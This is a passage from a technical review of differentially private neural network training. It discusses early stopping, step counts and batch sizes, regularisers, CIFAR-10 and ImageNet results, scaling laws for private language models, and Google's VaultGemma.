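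When the privacy guarantee was strong, training for too many steps still made the generated images worse on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Harder and colleagues think the generator was probably overfitting to the noise in the summary. They couldn't pick the checkpoint with the best score on the standard measure of image quality, because that measure uses the training images.

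They instead released a second summary with ten times as much noise and kept the checkpoint that matched it best. Since ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, the second summary adds only about 1% to the ρ of the main release. If the main release has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the total ε would rise to about 2.01. The trainer can compare any number of checkpoints against the second summary without further privacy loss. Because the noise in the two summaries is independent, a generator that fits the noise in the first gains no advantage on the second.

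*An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features and Public Labels* (Monir, Fauzan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to save privacy budget. It assumes that only the inputs are private. The method clips each output of the network's second-to-last layer at a threshold, then adds noise to these outputs rather than to the gradients. If the outputs grow until all of them exceed the threshold, clipping makes them identical and only the noise varies. The stopping rule therefore tracks the spread of the noisy outputs and ends training when that spread levels off over several epochs.

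The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network and clipping | Full run | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, fixed threshold | 60% at ε = 1.10 | 57.4% at ε = 0.85 |
| Small network, adaptive threshold | 61% at ε = 1.10 | 60.3% at ε = 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, fixed threshold | 78.4% at ε = 4 | 76.8% at ε = 2.34 |
| ResNet-18, adaptive threshold | 79.5% at ε = 4.46 | 78.9% at ε = 3.09 |

With a fixed threshold, ResNet-18's reported ε falls by about 40%, and it loses less than two points of accuracy. But these lower ε values are calculated from the step at which the rule happened to stop, which Rogers and colleagues warn about. Allowing for 100 possible stopping points, as in the correction above, would raise ε from 2.34 to roughly 2.7. The rule also needs a sensitivity setting, which Monir and colleagues set eight times higher for the small network than for ResNet-18. Tuning this setting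 on private data would add to the privacy loss.

A more basic problem with the method's accounting is that Monir and colleagues treat the updated weights as already private, but their algorithm adds no noise when it updates them. Backpropagation updates the weights that produce the noisy outputs by multiplying an error signal by the inputs to those layers, which contain no noise. Unless something else protects this step, the reported ε doesn't limit what the released weights reveal, with or without early stopping. The results show that the rule can detect when training has slowed, but not how much privacy it saves.

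### Setting the theorems' stopping times without the SNR

A trainer can set Bombari and Mondelli's stopping time in advance, because it depends only on the sizes of the dataset and the network, which are usually public. Their theorem requires every input to have the same length, but the trainer can rescale each input without using information from the others. The formula does not give the best constant, which may vary with the data. Since the curves for different network widths overlapped in their simulations, the trainer could estimate the constant with a narrow network on similar public data and use it for a wide one.

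Shi and colleagues' stopping time of about m/(η‖μ‖²) is harder to use, because it depends on the length of the signal, ‖μ‖. If the trainer's guess for this length is half the true value, the run will be four times as long as it should be. Noisy validation scores could replace the guess, because they show when the network has learned enough of the signal to classify new examples.

They couldn't replace the theorem's other use of the SNR, which is to set the privacy noise from the first step. In practice, the privacy budget would determine that noise. Privacy was very weak in Shi and colleagues' simulation, so it is still unclear whether a validation-based rule would find a good stopping point at a useful ε.

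## What longer private training runs show

The most accurate private image classifiers train for hundreds of passes over their data. This can be consistent with early stopping, because their batches are so large that hundreds of passes can take only a few thousand steps. At a fixed privacy budget, real networks have a best number of steps, as the theory predicts. They usually reach it while still fitting their training data poorly, so an extra regulariser has little overfitting to correct.

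### The best number of steps on CIFAR-10

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a 16-layer network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, with batches of 4,096. For each noise multiplier, they ran as many steps as the privacy budget allowed and retuned the step size. Accuracy on held-out images was highest at a noise multiplier of about 3, which allowed about 2,500 steps, or 230 passes over the data. Shorter runs with less noise and longer runs with more noise were both less accurate.

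Training accuracy peaked at about the same number of steps as test accuracy, so in longer runs the network got worse at classifying both new pictures and the ones it trained on. Overfitting doesn't explain this decline, because training accuracy would have kept rising if the network had been overfitting.

The single-weight example does not readily explain the decline, because a longer run with a smaller step size was just as good there, and De and colleagues did retune the step size. The decline may have occurred because they averaged the weights over recent steps. If the averaging covers a fixed number of steps, it smooths a smaller share of a longer run.

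A larger privacy budget ε makes longer training worthwhile. De and colleagues found that the best number of steps grew roughly in proportion to ε with other settings fixed. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), whose method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient, reports a similar but weaker trend. Its best CIFAR-10 runs took 840 steps at ε = 1 and 2,640 at ε = 8. The best step size also doubled, so step size times number of steps grew about sixfold. In Bombari and Mondelli's random features model, by contrast, the stopping time doesn't depend on ε. The extra training may serve to learn new features, which that model can't do.

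### Halting a longer run

Suppose someone plans 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 but stops after 2,500, because that is the best number of steps. The 10,000-step plan requires a noise multiplier of about 6, whereas a 2,500-step plan at the same ε would need about 3. By the approximate accounting rule for random batches, the stopped run has used an ε of only about 4. It is the same as a run planned for 2,500 steps at ε = 4, apart from any difference in how the step size changes.

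De and colleagues tuned the settings for each privacy budget, and with data augmentation their 16-layer network reached 79.5% accuracy at ε = 8 and 71.9% at ε = 4. These results suggest that halting the longer run would lower accuracy by seven or eight percentage points.

A halted run can also differ from a planned one because of the step-size schedule. Training usually ends with smaller steps, which let the weights settle, and a run halted halfway never reaches them. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, for up to 128,000 steps. They recorded the loss every 100 steps and used these values to predict how well shorter runs would do. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a private language model with a billion weights, instead used separate runs of five preset lengths,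 which reduced a tendency to overestimate the loss of short runs.

McKenna and colleagues kept the noise constant within each run, and the loss generally kept falling as training continued, as it did in the 200-step run of the single-weight example. They required their fitted curves to fall and treated small rises as measurement error.

### Fewer, larger steps on ImageNet

A similar search on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so De and colleagues chose a noise level that kept the number of steps manageable, and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander and colleagues searched using their small-batch runs at a fixed σ/B, which cut the computation by a factor of up to 128. These runs train similarly to the full-batch private run, but don't have its privacy guarantee. After finding good settings, they trained one model with the full batch and noise.

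For sensitive data such as patient records, Sander and colleagues suggest searching on similar public data instead.

They then varied the number of steps, changing the batch size to keep the simulated privacy budget nearly constant:

| Steps | Batch in the simulation | Step size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 756 | 64 | −6.2 points |
| 18,000 | 512 | 32 | +1.3 points |
| 72,000 | 256 | 8 | (baseline) |
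| 288,000 | 128 | 2 | −1.9 points |

In full-size runs at ε = 8, training for 18,000 steps with batches of 32,768 gave 39.2% accuracy, while 72,000 steps with batches of 16,384 gave 36.1%. The shorter run made about 460 passes over the data, compared with about 920 for the longer one. Its accuracy was still only about half of the 76.8% that the same kind of network reaches without privacy.

The better run didn't stop earlier in the sense that matters most in the theory. Step size times number of steps was the same in all four simulated runs, at 576,000. The privacy noise that builds up in each weight was nearly the same too. If we ignore the pull of the loss, its standard deviation after T steps is ησC√T/B. Substituting the approximate accounting rule, ρ = (B/n)²T/(2σ²), gives

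(step size × number of steps) · C/(n√(2ρ)).

The batch size and the number of steps cancel, except in their effect on the total amount of training. Sander and colleagues therefore compared ways of dividing the same amount of training into steps. They found that 9,000 steps were too coarse a division and that 288,000 brought no benefit. We can't tell from their search whether less total training would have been better.

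### Which ordinary regularisers still help

De and colleagues started by removing regularisers. They left out weight decay (a ridge-type penalty) and dropout because both lowered training and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they also removed label smoothing, which softens the target labels, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. They found that changes which improved training accuracy usually improved accuracy on new images too.

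The table shows the effect of successive changes to a 40-layer network at ε = 8. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation, batches of 256 | 67.9% | 66.3% | 1.6 points |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% | 3.4 points |
| Standardised weights | 74.7% | 71.2% | 3.5 points |
| 16 altered copies of each picture | 79.4% | 78.4% | 1.0 point |
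| Averaging the weights over time | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.8 points |

Without privacy, the same architecture exceeds 95% test accuracy, more than 15 points above the private network. A regulariser that closed the private network's remaining gap between training and test accuracy, without lowering training accuracy, would recover less than 2 of those points. Most of the shortfall comes from the private network's failure to fit its training images.

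Data augmentation was the exception among the usual regularisers. Training on one randomly cropped or flipped copy of each picture, the usual method, lowered accuracy, but De and colleagues raised training accuracy by 4.7 points and validation accuracy by 7.2 by averaging the gradients of 16 copies before clipping. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each person's pictures still contribute only one clipped gradient. About two-thirds of the validation gain therefore came from a better fit, and the rest from a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy.

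Weight decay doesn't always hurt private training. De and colleagues mention earlier work in which it improved privately trained BERT models, perhaps by limiting the build-up of privacy noise rather than by preventing overfitting.

### What goes wrong late in training

Ganesh and colleagues (2023) suggested that private training does badly because noise in the early steps keeps the network from finding a good region of weight space. Watson, Gan and colleagues tested this in *Inference and Interference* (2023) by switching between ordinary SGD and DP-SGD partway through training on CIFAR-10. A run that used DP-SGD throughout had an ε of about 7.

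The method used in the later epochs determined the final loss. Networks that finished with SGD reached similarly low losses whether their early training was private or not. When networks switched from SGD to DP-SGD, their loss rose to about the level of networks trained privately from the start. The single-weight example behaves the same way because, with a fixed step size and noise level, the error eventually stops depending on where training began.

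Starting from a pretrained network can still help if the trainer adapts the private phase to it. When De and colleagues started from a network pretrained on public ImageNet images, their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 rose from 81.4% to 96.7%. On ImageNet itself, they took a network pretrained on four billion other images and trained only its last layer privately, for 1,000 steps with batches of 262,144. It reached 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% after fine-tuning without privacy.

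Watson and colleagues also tested noise and clipping separately, at the levels DP-SGD needed for ε = 1. Noise alone gave a ResNet-18 the same final test accuracy as ordinary SGD, while clipping alone lowered it considerably. The noise-only run is a fairly direct test of whether noise of this size regularises an ordinary image classifier, and test accuracy did not improve.

Noise is still harmful in DP-SGD. Watson and colleagues argue that without clipping, larger gradients can correct the deviations that noise causes. Clipping limits this correction, so the two do more damage together. Some of the harm from clipping alone may come from slower training, since they compared the methods at the same step size and number of epochs. A larger step size might have recovered some of the lost performance.

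### Larger batches and smaller language models

McKenna and colleagues asked how to divide a limited amount of computation between model size, batch size and number of steps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise, then used privacy accounting to predict the best settings for other budgets and dataset sizes. For 10 million people who each contribute one piece of text, they predicted:

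| ε | Weights | Steps | Batch size | Passes over the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 75 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 240 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 70 million | 12,000 | 740,000 | 890 | 2.15 |
| 64 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 4,300 | 1.66 |

At these settings, further computation would bring little or no improvement. The numbers of passes are calculated from the other columns. From ε = 1 to ε = 16, the best batch size becomes more than nine times as large, but the number of steps rises by only a quarter. The best model is also much smaller with privacy, with about 100 million weights for 10²² arithmetic operations, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

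When computation is more limited, a larger ε slightly favours smaller batches, more steps and a larger model. But many combinations of these settings come within 1% of the lowest loss, so the exact number of steps often matters little.

The predictions can't show whether long private runs overfit. Every actual run used less than one pass over its text, so each batch was new to the model and the training loss was also an estimate of the test loss. The prediction of 4,300 passes depends on the assumption that repeated text is as useful as fresh text. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results best describe settings where each person keeps supplying new text.

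More recent experiments confirm that private training needs large batches when the number of passes is limited. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) found that privacy made the best batch 15 to 300 times larger at a fixed number of passes or words processed. The best private run therefore takes far fewer steps than the best non-private one. However, a run can have too few steps. In private fine-tuning, *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the noise accumulated over the run explained the best batch size only after allowing for a minimum number of steps.

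### VaultGemma

Google used these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes it as the largest open language model trained privately from scratch. Google trained it for 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 text sequences, at ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, or four passes over a collection of 13 trillion.

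With batches this large, the total length of the noise at each step was only about 4% of the clipping length, even though the model had a billion weights. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

Computing power limited this run, so its 100,000 steps don't mark the point at which further training becomes harmful. The noise multiplier was 0.61, well below the value of about 2 at which larger batches stop reducing the noise. By the approximate accounting rule, a batch about 45 times as large would have cut the noise per step to roughly one-fourteenth at the same ε and number of steps.

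Large-scale overfitting is unlikely in Google's model, because the training collection contains about 13,000 tokens for every weight and the model saw each token only about four times. Google's report doesn't compare the loss on training text with the loss on new text, but it does include a test of memorisation. Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate. A regulariser would therefore have very little overfitting to prevent in a model like this.

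VaultGemma is still much weaker than a recent non-private model of similar size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Its BoolQ score is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "yes" would score about 62%. VaultGemma also uses the data and most of the design of the older Gemma 2, so privacy isn't the only difference between it and Gemma 3. To measure fairly how much privacy lowers performance, VaultGemma would have to be compared with a non-private model with the same design and data.

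*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of factual claims that were correct in text generated by the same three models. On AI topics, the average was 43% for VaultGemma, 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma was about as accurate as GPT-2, at 39% to 40%, while Gemma 3 reached 50%.

The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which directly causes some loss of factual knowledge. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model can learn facts that appear in many sequences but essentially can't learn a fact that appears in only one. Feldman identified the same drawback for rare examples.
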